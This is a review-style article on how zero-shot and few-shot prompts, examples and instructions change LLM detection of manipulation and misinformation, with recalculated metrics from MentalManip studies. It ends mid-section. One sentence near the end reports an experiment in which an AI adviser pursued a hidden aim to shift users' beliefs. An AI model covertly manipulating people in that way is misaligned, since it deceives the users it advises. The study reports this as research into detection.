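# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting for detecting manipulation and misinformation: how examples and instructions change the results

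## How a prompt turns a language model into a manipulation detector

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its billions of numerical weights until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) well across a very large body of writing. To check whether a message is manipulative, a user can therefore write a prompt, which is the question followed by the message, and read the model's continuation as the answer. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so a detector takes minutes to build, and changing a sentence in the prompt produces a different detector. Fine-tuning, the older method, trains the weights further on labelled data, usually thousands of texts or more.

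A zero-shot prompt contains instructions but no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt also contains a small number of example texts with their correct labels. A one-shot prompt has one example, and a two-shot prompt has two. The instructions are everything in the prompt except the examples and the text to be judged: the question, any definitions, the rules, and the answer format.

### Three labelling tasks

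Before a model can detect manipulation, misinformation or propaganda, people have to define the task by choosing a fixed set of labels and collecting texts labeled with them. The task is rather different for each of the three.

For misinformation, the label is usually true or false. *Explore the Potential of LLMs in Misinformation Detection* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes misinformation as false information that people spread deliberately to deceive, but its task is to decide whether a news item is true, so the label doesn't cover intent. One of its datasets takes items from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. Often the text alone isn't enough to settle whether an item is true. If an item reports that a minister resigned on Tuesday, the model can only go by how the item sounds, unless it learned in training or finds in the prompt whether the minister resigned.

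Propaganda detection tasks involve identifying persuasion techniques. Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, ran a public competition on memes with a list of 22 techniques, 20 of which can occur in text. The techniques include loaded language, whataboutism (answering a criticism with a charge of hypocrisy) and bandwagon (appealing to what everyone else is supposedly doing). A text can carry several labels or none, and one version of the task also required identifying the exact words in which each technique occurs. Dimitrov and colleagues distinguish this from fact-checking, and for most techniques the distinction holds, since a true statement can be as loaded as a false one. The distinction is not complete, though, because spotting a straw man requires some idea of what the opponent really said.

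Manipulation is the least precise of the three terms. Here, a message is manipulative when its author tries to influence the reader through pressure, guilt, fear or concealment instead of reasons the reader could weigh. An annotator can see the technique in the wording but has to infer the intent, and that inference depends on who is talking to whom. For example, "Tell me by tonight or I'm booking without you" is ordinary planning between colleagues but may be a threat between partners.

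How the labels were made matters too. Dimitrov and colleagues had annotators judge each meme alone and then meet to agree on a final label. They also describe an earlier news corpus in which every article simply had its outlet's label. The classifier trained on it did well on outlets in its training data and much worse on new ones, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the outlets.

### One message under three prompts

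Take an invented message:

> Every family on our street has signed. The only ones holding out are parents who don't care what happens to other people's children. The list closes tonight.

The street may well have signed and the list may well close tonight, so a misinformation detector has little to catch. A manipulation detector has plenty. The shortest zero-shot prompt would be:

> Is the following message manipulative? Answer with one word, yes or no. Message: [the petition message]. Answer:

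A zero-shot prompt with a definition puts a rule in front of the same question:

> A message is manipulative if it pushes the reader to act through guilt, fear or social pressure instead of reasons. A deadline or a firm request is not manipulative in itself. Is the following message manipulative? Answer with one word, yes or no. Message: [the petition message]. Answer:

A few-shot prompt, here a two-shot one, leaves the rule out and shows cases:

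> Is the following message manipulative? Answer with one word, yes or no. Message: The council votes on Monday, so please sign by Friday if you agree. Answer: no. Message: A real friend wouldn't need to ask why I want the money. Answer: yes. Message: [the petition message]. Answer:

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, write the general form of a prompt as I ⊕ T(x₁, y₁) ⊕ … ⊕ T(xₖ, yₖ) ⊕ Q(x). I is the instruction, each T is an example text x with its label y, Q is the text to be judged, and ⊕ means "followed by". A zero-shot prompt (k = 0) contains only I and Q. A scoring program then looks for a label in the model's answer. If it finds none, the answer is a parse failure.

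The two examples repeat the label names and the one-word format. They also suggest that "yes" and "no" are equally common, which may be far from the real rate. Both examples are near the boundary between the labels; the council message, for instance, has a deadline but is still labeled "no". The definition covers the same point in general terms, so a definition and a set of examples can partly replace each other.

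### What examples do: GPT-3 and after

In-context learning happens when examples in the prompt change a model's answers while its weights stay fixed. Most advice on the subject is based on experiments from 2020 to 2022 that used models now long outdated, but later work has checked much of what they found.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the idea famous with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They tested it with no examples, with one, and with as many as fitted into its input, typically 10 to 100. On the quiz dataset TriviaQA, its accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On a puzzle that required removing stray punctuation from inside a word, accuracy rose from 8% to 45% to 67%. Such puzzles hardly occur in ordinary text, so the examples must have helped considerably. Examples made little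 difference on a set of hard school science questions, where GPT-3 scored 51.4%, 53.2% and 51.5%. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4% with 32 examples, no better than chance, and rewording the task in several ways did not fix this. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, which is also what checking a claim against a source requires.

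A year later Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed that such scores could change sharply with the order of the examples. When they reordered the same four labelled film-review sentences, the accuracy of a small GPT-3 (2.7 billion weights) at telling positive from negative reviews ranged from 54.3%, barely better than chance, to 93.4%. Zhao and colleagues traced the swings to the model's biases towards labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and label words that were common in the training text. After three positive examples and a final negative one, the model classified nearly 90% of the reviews as negative.

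Because of the bias towards frequent labels, a model given one example tends to repeat that example's label. One example can therefore give worse results than none. On a dataset with fourteen topics, the small GPT-3's accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one. But the full-size GPT-3's accuracy rose from 22.0% to 79.3% on the same dataset, so a single example doesn't always hurt.

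Zhao and colleagues proposed calibration, which measures the bias and corrects for it. They gave the model "N/A" in place of a review. An unbiased detector would split evenly between the labels, but GPT-3 put 61.8% on "positive". Calibration divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for "N/A". A review that scores 55% positive then gets 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for negative, so its label changes to negative. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and removed the drop in accuracy from zero examples to one on three of the four datasets that had shown it. It needs the model's label probabilities, so someone who sees only the written answer can't use it. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later method that estimates the bias from random words in the task's own texts instead of "N/A".

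In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) varied only the order of the examples in a prompt. They tested all 24 orders of four sentiment examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. Some orders gave accuracy above 85%, and others gave accuracy near 50%. Calibration raised the scores, but they still varied widely between orders. Good orders also did not transfer between models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with one model but 51.6% with a smaller model from the same family.

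Accuracy varies less in more recent models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested fourteen open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, plus OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, on topic classification, general knowledge and mathematics. They tried ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged about 2.0 points when they reordered the examples and about 2.3 when they used different ones. With ten random orders, a standard deviation of two points implies a gap of roughly six points between the best and the worst, still enough to hide a modest gain from better wording. Li and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, so their results don't show how steady those are.

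### Whether the labels in the examples matter

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested which parts of an example affect a model's performance. They gave six models 16 examples each and scored each model in two ways. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 on average in classification. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the label names with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. When texts and labels were no longer paired, the examples gave little or no advantage over having none. Scores also rose little beyond eight examples. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mostly show the model which labels exist, what kind of text to expect and what an answer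 looks like, and that the skill comes from training.

If the labels on a prompt's examples hardly matter, that would be a problem for manipulation detection. Research teams draw the line between firm and manipulative language in different places, and no set of examples could show a model where a given team draws it.

The result did not hold in general. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, one of the models Min and colleagues had used, on a hate speech dataset and found a gap of about 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels they corrupted. They also found that labels mattered least on tasks the model could barely do, so including those datasets in an average makes the effect of labels look smaller.

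Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured performance with every number of examples from zero up to the limit of the model's input. Random labels on the examples nearly always hurt performance when the model was better than guessing to begin with. The researchers think Min and colleagues missed this because they looked at final answers rather than probabilities, stopped at 16 examples, used mostly small models and included tasks on which those models were close to guessing. One test used private messages between two of the paper's authors, which could not have been in any model's training data. LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, learned from the examples alone to tell the two writers apart.

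Examples can therefore move the boundary, but they may not move it all the way to a new definition. When Kossen and colleagues gave labels that contradicted what the model already expected, performance levelled off before the model fully adopted the new rule, and none of the extra instructions they tried fixed this. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, marking every negative text "positive" and every positive text "negative". One large OpenAI model followed the swap, and its accuracy against the true labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models mostly ignored the swap, as did versions of Google's PaLM trained to follow instructions, whose accuracy never fell clearly below chance. PaLM without that training fell as low as 31%. "Manipulative" has a strong everyday meaning, so a team with an unusual definition should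 probably expect similar resistance.

### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offered a theory of why examples work at all. In their account a model has met many kinds of document in training, each with its own hidden concept, and has to work out which concept governs the text in front of it. The prediction is an average over concepts:

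p(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each example shifts weight towards the concepts that predicted its label well. Suppose one concept gives each observed label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Two examples then favour the first concept by a factor of 1.8² ≈ 3, and eight examples by 1.8⁸ ≈ 110. In the two-shot prompt above, "mentions money" fits both examples as well as "manipulative" does. With so few examples, only the instructions and the model's prior expectations rule out "mentions money", until someone adds a harmless message about money with the label "no".

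Xie and colleagues proved that a model given enough examples will infer the right concept, provided that the information each example carries about the concept outweighs the noise from joining unrelated texts. The proof concerns an idealised model of language, and they tested it on small networks with artificial data, where zero-shot prompts sometimes beat few-shot ones. The theory fits Min and colleagues' result well, because the texts and label names narrow down the concept even when the labels are wrong. Support for applying it to real models was weak at first. Kossen and colleagues criticised the arguments as largely theoretical, and they found that models rely more on the examples nearest the question, which a learner that weighed all examples equally would not do. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also describes the earlier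 Bayesian work as set in toy domains, and it develops a version for large models.

None of this shows how many examples work best. Dwivedi and Soni gave five inexpensive models 200 news articles to sort into four topics, with zero to eight examples. Two models did best with no examples, two with two and one with eight. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 to 0.86 in macro-F1 (a score explained below) with a single example, but fell to 0.55 with eight. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.91 with no examples to 0.64 with two. However, a prompt with two examples leaves at least two of the four topics without one, and Dwivedi and Soni always grouped the examples by class. The biases that Zhao and colleagues described could therefore account for part of the 70B model's drop.

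### Two ways of counting

Some researchers use "16-shot" to mean 16 examples in the whole prompt, and others use it to mean 16 examples for each label, so two "16-shot" prompts can differ greatly in length.

| Study | What k counts | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, SuperGLUE language tasks | total | 32 |
| Min and colleagues | total | 16 |
| Wei and colleagues | per class | 16 per class: 32 with two labels, 96 with six |
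| Li and colleagues, four news topics | total | 8 (2 per class) |
| Dwivedi and Soni, four news topics | total | 0 to 8 |

The total number of examples in a prompt also doesn't show how they are split between labels. Min and colleagues drew their 16 examples at random, so a two-label prompt might well have had eleven examples of one label and five of the other.

### Scoring a detector

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly. Precision (P) is the share of flagged texts that should be flagged, and recall (R) is the share of texts that should be flagged that the detector does flag. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is low whenever either is low. Macro-F1 computes F1 separately for each class and averages the results with equal weight, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

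Suppose that 70 of 100 messages are manipulative. One detector says "yes" every time. Another flags 60 messages, 50 of them rightly.

| | Always "yes" | Flags 60, 50 rightly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Precision, manipulative | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recall, manipulative | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| F1, manipulative | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| F1, not manipulative | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

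Accuracy does not distinguish the two detectors, and F1 on the manipulative class alone is higher for the one that never reads the message. Macro-F1 clearly separates them. Any result needs to be reported with the constant baseline, which is the score of a classifier that gives every text the most common label. An accuracy of 0.70 is informative on a balanced dataset but not on this one.

All these scores treat the human labels as correct. Annotator agreement measures how often people independently choose the same label, and the usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. Two annotators who each call 70 of 100 messages manipulative would agree on about 58 by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). If they agree on 85, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.64. When kappa is low, a detector can lose points for giving a label that some reasonable readers would also choose.

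Published results sometimes match the constant baseline. On a dataset of English news headlines, Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.05% for Vicuna, a small open model, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. This was the highest accuracy of any prompted model on the dataset, but the macro-F1 was 0.471. A detector with the same accuracy that never correctly identifies a text of the rarer class has an F1 of 2 × 0.8905 / 1.8905 = 0.942 on the common class and zero on the other, which also averages to 0.471.

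Chen and colleagues attributed the low macro-F1 scores to class imbalance, but they still concluded from accuracy that adding a definition of fake news to the prompt helps. They tested GPT-3.5 and four open models of six or seven billion weights, all from before 2025, on three datasets. The definition raised accuracy in 13 of 15 cases but macro-F1 in only 7. With the Chinese-English model GLM on the headlines, accuracy rose from 85.76% to 88.37% while macro-F1 fell from 54.58 to 46.91, again the value for a detector that catches nothing in the rarer class. Much of these models' apparent improvement in understanding the task may have come from giving the common answer more often.

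## Manipulative dialogue: no examples, three examples and 42 reasoned examples

Research on manipulation in conversation relies heavily on one dataset, *MentalManip*, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built from film scripts. They call a dialogue manipulative if one speaker uses language to influence or control the other's psychological state or perception for their own benefit. Several teams have since tried zero-shot and few-shot prompts on it. This offers a rare chance to compare results on nearly the same texts, although the comparison is harder than the published tables suggest.

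### From film scripts to labels

The scripts came from the Cornell Movie Dialogs Corpus, which holds 220,579 exchanges from 617 films. Manipulation is rare even in films, so Wang and colleagues looked for likely cases by searching for 175 phrases that advice websites attribute to manipulators, such as "you are too sensitive". They also had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, flag dialogues across the whole corpus. They checked 1,378 of the flagged dialogues by hand and found that only 464 had been flagged correctly. They then trained a small classifier on the hand-checked dialogues and used it to pick the more likely cases from everything GPT-4 Turbo had flagged.

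Many of the harmless dialogues are in the dataset because a phrase list or GPT-4 Turbo mistook them for manipulation, so they are harder to classify than ordinary small talk, and this affects every score below. A detector would probably raise fewer false alarms (flags on texts that aren't manipulative) in everyday conversation. Its precision could still be much lower there, because most conversations contain no manipulation.

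Seventeen college students labelled the dialogues, with three students labelling each one. They first decided whether a dialogue contained manipulation and, if it did, picked techniques from a list of 11, such as intimidation, feigning innocence and playing the victim. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators, was 0.596 on the first question, which is usually considered moderate agreement. Some annotators recognised the films. Some also reported that long sessions made them oversensitive to manipulation.

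The dataset has two versions. The majority version contains all 4,000 dialogues, each with the label that at least two of the three annotators chose, and 2,818 (70.5%) are labelled manipulative. The consensus version contains only the 2,915 dialogues on which all three agreed, and 2,016 (69.2%) of those are labelled manipulative.

### Adding three examples

The zero-shot prompt asked whether a dialogue contained "elements of mental manipulation" and told the model to answer only yes or no. It did not define manipulation. The few-shot prompt added three randomly chosen dialogues with their answers, two manipulative and one not. Wang and colleagues tested both prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B. Both models are long outdated, so their scores are only of historical interest.

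| Detector | Majority version: accuracy | Majority version: macro-F1 | Consensus version: accuracy | Consensus version: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, zero-shot | 0.632 | 0.602 | 0.657 | 0.629 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 0.672 | 0.627 | 0.724 | 0.683 |
| Llama-2-13B, zero-shot | 0.721 | 0.432 | 0.696 | 0.450 |
| Llama-2-13B, three examples | 0.726 | 0.486 | 0.715 | 0.602 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on MentalManip | 0.748 | 0.673 | 0.768 | 0.731 |
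| Always "manipulative" (calculated) | about 0.72 | about 0.42 | 0.684 | 0.406 |

The last row doesn't appear in the paper, but its figures follow from the published results. On the majority version, one fine-tuned classifier never flagged anything and scored 0.280, so 28% of the test dialogues were harmless and about 72% were manipulative. Both of GPT-4 Turbo's accuracies on that version are below the baseline of always answering "manipulative", by about nine points without examples and five with them. Its macro-F1 is far above the baseline's, which shows that it could partly distinguish manipulative dialogues from harmless ones, but it answered "no" too often for a test in which most dialogues are manipulative.

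Llama-2-13B did the reverse. Its zero-shot recall on the majority version was 0.997 because it flagged nearly everything, and that alone gave it a higher accuracy than GPT-4 Turbo. Wang and colleagues also ran the zero-shot prompt on all 899 harmless dialogues in the consensus version. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of them, and Llama-2-13B flagged 879.

The paper's appendix gives counts for the consensus test set, which has 583 dialogues, 399 of them manipulative. With three examples, GPT-4 Turbo caught 316 manipulative dialogues instead of 272, while its false alarms rose from 73 to 78. Overall, it classified 39 more dialogues correctly. Even on the least favourable assumption about which answers changed, this gain is about twice its standard error, so the choice of test dialogues probably doesn't explain it, though the choice of examples might.

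The mix of manipulative and non-manipulative examples might also have affected the results. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 345 of the 583 dialogues as manipulative without examples and 394 with them, while Llama-2-13B went down from 574 to about 495. Both moved closer to the true figure of 399, or 68%. Two of the three examples (67%) were manipulative. A model that only matched its rate of "yes" answers to the examples would have improved on this test set, but it might have done worse on one where manipulation was rare.

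*Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (Ma, Na and colleagues, 2024) happened to use the opposite mix, one manipulative example and two harmless ones. It tested a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo on a sample from the consensus version, about 876 dialogues judging by the error counts. Without examples, the model did about as well as in Wang and colleagues' test. With three examples, its recall rose only from 0.691 to 0.702, compared with a rise from 0.682 to 0.792 with the other mix. Its accuracy rose from 0.677 to 0.687, still slightly below the constant baseline of 0.69.

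This only partly supports the idea that the mix of examples matters. If the model had copied the proportions in the prompt, it should have flagged fewer dialogues than before, but it flagged five more. Neither team reports scores for a second set of examples, so the difference could also come from three unusually helpful dialogues in one prompt or three unhelpful ones in the other.

### Reasoning before the answer

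In *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared four prompts on the consensus version, using two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o. The first was a plain zero-shot prompt. The second added three random examples, again two manipulative and one not. The third was a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

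For the fourth method, two students wrote step-by-step reasoning for 42 randomly chosen dialogues. Yang and colleagues say they used these examples to train the model for chain-of-thought prompting. They describe the method as prompting throughout, but do not say whether every prompt included all 42 examples.

The last column of the table is a recalculation from their figures.

| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Implied share manipulative |
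|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.750 | 0.827 | 0.693 | 0.620 | 68% |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 0.789 | 0.769 | 0.702 | 0.659 | 68% |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot chain of thought | 0.725 | 0.951 | 0.721 | 0.579 | 68% |
| GPT-3.5, 42 reasoned examples | 0.714 | 0.909 | 0.722 | 0.673 | 61% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.741 | 0.952 | 0.739 | 0.617 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 0.749 | 0.980 | 0.762 | 0.641 | 68% |
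| GPT-4o, zero-shot chain of thought | 0.729 | 0.950 | 0.724 | 0.586 | 68% |
| GPT-4o, 42 reasoned examples | 0.769 | 0.909 | 0.778 | 0.750 | 61% |

The two rows with 42 reasoned examples can't come from the same test set as the other six. They show the highest accuracy and macro-F1 for both models, which Yang and colleagues credit to the structured reasoning. GPT-4o's macro-F1 of 0.750 is higher than the 0.731 that Wang and colleagues got from fine-tuning a model on the training set, which would be impressive if the scores were comparable.

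### Recovering the size of the test set

Precision, recall and accuracy together fix the share of positives in a test set. Call that share s. Out of all the dialogues, a detector misses s × (1 − recall) and wrongly flags s × (recall / precision − recall). These are the only two ways to be wrong, so they add up to 1 − accuracy. Solving for s gives:

share of positives = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

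For GPT-4o with three examples, this is 0.238 / 0.348, or about 68%. With 42 examples, it is 0.222 / 0.364, or about 61%. The published scores are rounded to three decimals, which can shift the second figure by less than half a percentage point, too little to account for the seven-point gap.

A test set of 18 dialogues, 11 of them manipulative, would explain both odd rows exactly. GPT-4o would have caught 10 of the 11 and wrongly flagged 3 of the 7 harmless ones. That gives a precision of 10/13 = 0.769, a recall of 10/11 = 0.909, an accuracy of 14/18 = 0.778 and a macro-F1 of 0.750, all matching the table. GPT-3.5's four scores also match if it caught 10 and wrongly flagged 4, which would give it 13 correct answers, one fewer than GPT-4o.

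This is an inference, since Yang and colleagues do not state the size of their test set. Multiples of 18 also fit (36 dialogues with 22 manipulative, for instance), and so might some larger sets with a similar share of manipulative dialogues. The 42 annotated dialogues also point to a test set of 18, since together they would make 60, split 70:30. One would expect that split if the students had written reasoning for 60 dialogues and the team had then held some back for testing.

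If the test set did have 18 dialogues, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's accuracy runs from about 0.55 to 0.91. Every other accuracy in the table lies inside that interval, as does the constant baseline of 0.61 for those 18 dialogues. With 36 dialogues, the interval would still run from about 0.62 to 0.88. So the experiment doesn't show whether 42 reasoned examples work better than three plain ones.

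The fourth prompt has 42 examples where the second has three, and it also adds reasoning to each one. Yang and colleagues did not test 42 examples without reasoning or three with it, so even a larger test set could not have shown which change produced any gain.

### Over-flagging when the model reasons without examples

The other six rows are more trustworthy. The figures in five of them are consistent, to the third decimal, with a test set of 583 dialogues, 399 of them manipulative, which is the size and mix of Wang and colleagues' consensus test set. The sixth, GPT-3.5 with zero-shot chain of thought, comes close. We can therefore work out how many errors of each kind the models made.

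| Model and prompt | Missed, of 399 manipulative | Wrongly flagged, of 184 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 69 | 110 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 92 | 82 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot chain of thought | about 20 | about 144 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 19 | 133 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 8 | 131 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot chain of thought | 20 | 141 |

GPT-4o flagged more than 70% of the harmless dialogues with each of the three prompts. Adding three examples had almost no effect on these false alarms. It helped the model catch 11 more manipulative dialogues, but the model had been missing only 19, so catching more could raise accuracy only slightly. With GPT-3.5, the examples reduced false alarms but led to 23 more misses. The number of dialogues it flagged fell from 440 to 389, closer to the 399 that were manipulative. The examples also moved the counts for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B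 towards 399, but GPT-4o's count rose from 513 to 522.

Asking for reasoning without examples made the over-flagging slightly worse with GPT-4o and much worse with GPT-3.5. Yang and colleagues read some of GPT-4o's written reasoning to find out why. It put too much weight on single verbal cues, tended to find conflict, and treated fragmented or informal speech as a sign of manipulation and vague or neutral replies as suspicious. They suspect that the models start with a wrong idea of mental manipulation and that reasoning step by step reinforces it. That seems plausible, especially if their prompt, like Wang and colleagues' original, contained no definition. However, they only checked the reasoning quickly by hand and report no counts.

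They also suggest that chain of thought without examples suits more complex models less well. By accuracy, it was the second-best prompt for GPT-3.5 and the worst for GPT-4o. This difference looks like a product of the measure, since by macro-F1 it was the worst prompt for both models. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose because it answered "yes" far more often on a test set where "yes" is usually right, whereas GPT-4o was already answering "yes" nearly nine times out of ten. GPT-4o got only nine fewer of the 583 dialogues right than with the plain zero-shot prompt.

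Ma and colleagues found that zero-shot chain of thought helped their GPT-4 Turbo preview model. Accuracy rose from 0.677 to 0.703 and macro-F1 from 0.649 to 0.670. These scores were slightly below those of their own method, which first asks the model what each speaker intends. The errors shifted in much the same direction, with 28 fewer misses and 5 more false alarms. Without chain of thought, the model had nearly twice as many misses as false alarms, so answering "yes" more often improved its results. A team deciding whether to ask for reasoning would do well to count its detector's misses and false alarms first.

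### Naming the technique

Wang and colleagues also set a harder task, naming the techniques used in a dialogue already known to be manipulative. This time the prompt defined each of the 11 techniques, and the few-shot version added two examples. With the examples, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy doubled from 0.111 to 0.224. Because a dialogue can have several labels, accuracy presumably counts an answer as correct only if the whole set is right. Macro-F1, which gives partial credit, rose only from 0.376 to 0.394.

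The difference comes largely from how many techniques the model named. Recall divided by precision is the number of labels a model gives for each label in the correct answers. For GPT-4 Turbo that figure fell from 2.0 without examples to 1.4 with two, and for Llama-2-13B it fell from 2.6 to 0.9. Without examples, GPT-4 Turbo found nearly all the cases of playing the victim, but it was right in fewer than 6% of the dialogues to which it gave that label. Two examples showed it that a typical answer names few techniques, but they seem to have taught it little about telling the techniques apart. Llama-2-13B's macro-F1 even fell, from 0.233 to 0.193, while its accuracy rose from 0.025 to 0.205.

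Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, report a steeper rise on the same task. They give GPT-4o's accuracy as 0.11 with no examples, 0.22 with examples, 0.35 with a chain-of-thought prompt and 0.45 with their own prompt, which has the model list what each speaker does before drawing conclusions. For the first two prompts, precision, recall, accuracy and macro-F1 are all within about 0.01 of the figures Wang and colleagues published for GPT-4 Turbo. Two different models could hardly match so closely by chance, so Khanna and colleagues may have carried over the older figures. If they did, the jump from 0.22 to 0.35 reflects a change of model as well as a change of prompt.

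Their results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, don't have this problem. Accuracy was 0.02 with no examples, 0.04 with examples and 0.19 with chain of thought. Macro-F1 was nearly the same with no examples (0.17) as with chain of thought (0.18), and lower with examples (0.11). Here as well, most of the gain in accuracy probably reflects tidier answers.

### Newer models and a second set of annotators

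Models newer than GPT-4o also over-flag. In *MENTALMAC*, Gao, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2025 without examples on their own split of the consensus version. The test set has 583 dialogues, 403 of them manipulative, so labeling every dialogue manipulative would give 69.1% accuracy.

| Zero-shot detector | Accuracy | Recall | Macro-F1 | Harmless dialogues wrongly flagged (calculated) |
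|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 72.6% | 96.0% | 57.0% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.9% | 98.8% | 57.1% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.6% | 92.1% | 64.9% | 64% |

GPT-5 Chat, released two years after GPT-4 Turbo, had a lower macro-F1 than the older model had in Wang and colleagues' zero-shot test. Gao and colleagues gave these models no examples, so their experiment can't show whether three dialogues would have restrained the models' predictions. Fine-tuning helped more than using a newer model. After Gao's team trained an open four-billion-parameter model on the labelled dialogues, artificial variations on them and a larger model's explanations, it reached 78.6% accuracy and 72.9% macro-F1.

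These models don't always over-flag. Gao and colleagues also tested them on LegalCon, a set of courtroom dialogues, where GPT-5 Chat caught only 45.7% of the manipulative ones, though 93.5% of its flags were right. Presumably the model treats pressure from a lawyer as a normal part of the job. The threshold at which a model labels dialogue manipulative therefore varies with the setting, and a prompt tuned to reduce over-flagging on film scripts could make the model miss even more manipulation in courtroom dialogues.

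Gao and colleagues limited the output of small models to a single token, which left no room to reason. Qwen2.5-3B's recall fell from 61.8% to 15.1% with a chain-of-thought prompt, but because of this limit, the small models' scores don't show whether reasoning helps or hurts.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*, used artificial voices to turn dialogues from the consensus version into speech. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model that accepts audio, four examples, two per class, and no definitions of the techniques. It caught 87 of 250 manipulative recordings (35%) and got 74 of 90 harmless ones right (82%). They attribute the low recall to speech being harder than text, but they did not run the same model on the transcripts. They had also rejected Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, because it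 flagged too much in trials, and a model chosen partly for flagging less could be expected to miss more.

Their check on the labels is more useful for judging prompts than the rest of their work. Eight student volunteers read 100 of the dialogues as text. The original annotators had unanimously called half of these manipulative and the other half harmless. The volunteers' majority verdict agreed with the original label on 72 dialogues, rejecting 19 of the 50 "manipulative" labels and 9 of the 50 "harmless" ones. Volunteers who judged this way would have an accuracy of about 0.68 on a test set with Wang and colleagues' mix, which is 68% manipulative. That is no better than always answering "yes", and it is lower than GPT-5 Chat's score.

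The volunteers may be partly at fault, since they agreed only moderately with one another even when the researchers kept just the four most consistent. But if careful readers can differ this much over dialogues that were supposed to be clear, a prompt that gains two or three points on MentalManip may only have brought the model's answers closer to the judgments of 17 particular students.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people talk with an AI adviser, which in some conditions had a hidden aim, and measured how much their beliefs changed. They then ran the prompts from four earlier detection projects, including MentalManip, on the conversations. The prompts' detections did not correlate with the size of the change in belief. This doesn't make the labels wrong, because a failed attempt at manipulation is still manipulative, but it makes the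 number of flags a poor measure of harm.

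## Election posts sorted into six kinds of manipulation: when examples break the answer format

On MentalManip, three examples usually moved a detector's scores by a few points. Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, report a much larger effect in the wrong direction. Adding examples to a prompt for sorting election-related texts raised the share of texts with no usable answer from 1.4% to 52.9%. They conclude that few-shot prompting can make a classifier far less reliable, but their figures suggest two narrower causes, conflicting answer formats and an incomplete list of labels.

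### Three prompts for 900 texts

The six labels come from the psychologist Sander van der Linden. They are discrediting (attacking someone's credibility without proof), emotion (stirring up fear or anger), polarization (setting groups against each other), impersonation (faking a credible source), conspiracy (alleging secret plots without evidence) and trolling (provoking people to disrupt a discussion).

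The team's follow-up paper, *Cognitive Threat Detection for SOC Operations* (2026), describes the texts as 300 news articles, 300 tweets from around the 2020 US election and 300 political statements. The source datasets include truth ratings for each item but no labels for manipulation.

Madhavan and colleagues ran each text six times with each prompt on GPT-4 Turbo, a long-outdated model. They set the temperature to 1, so the model drew each token at random according to its own probabilities, and its answers could differ between runs.

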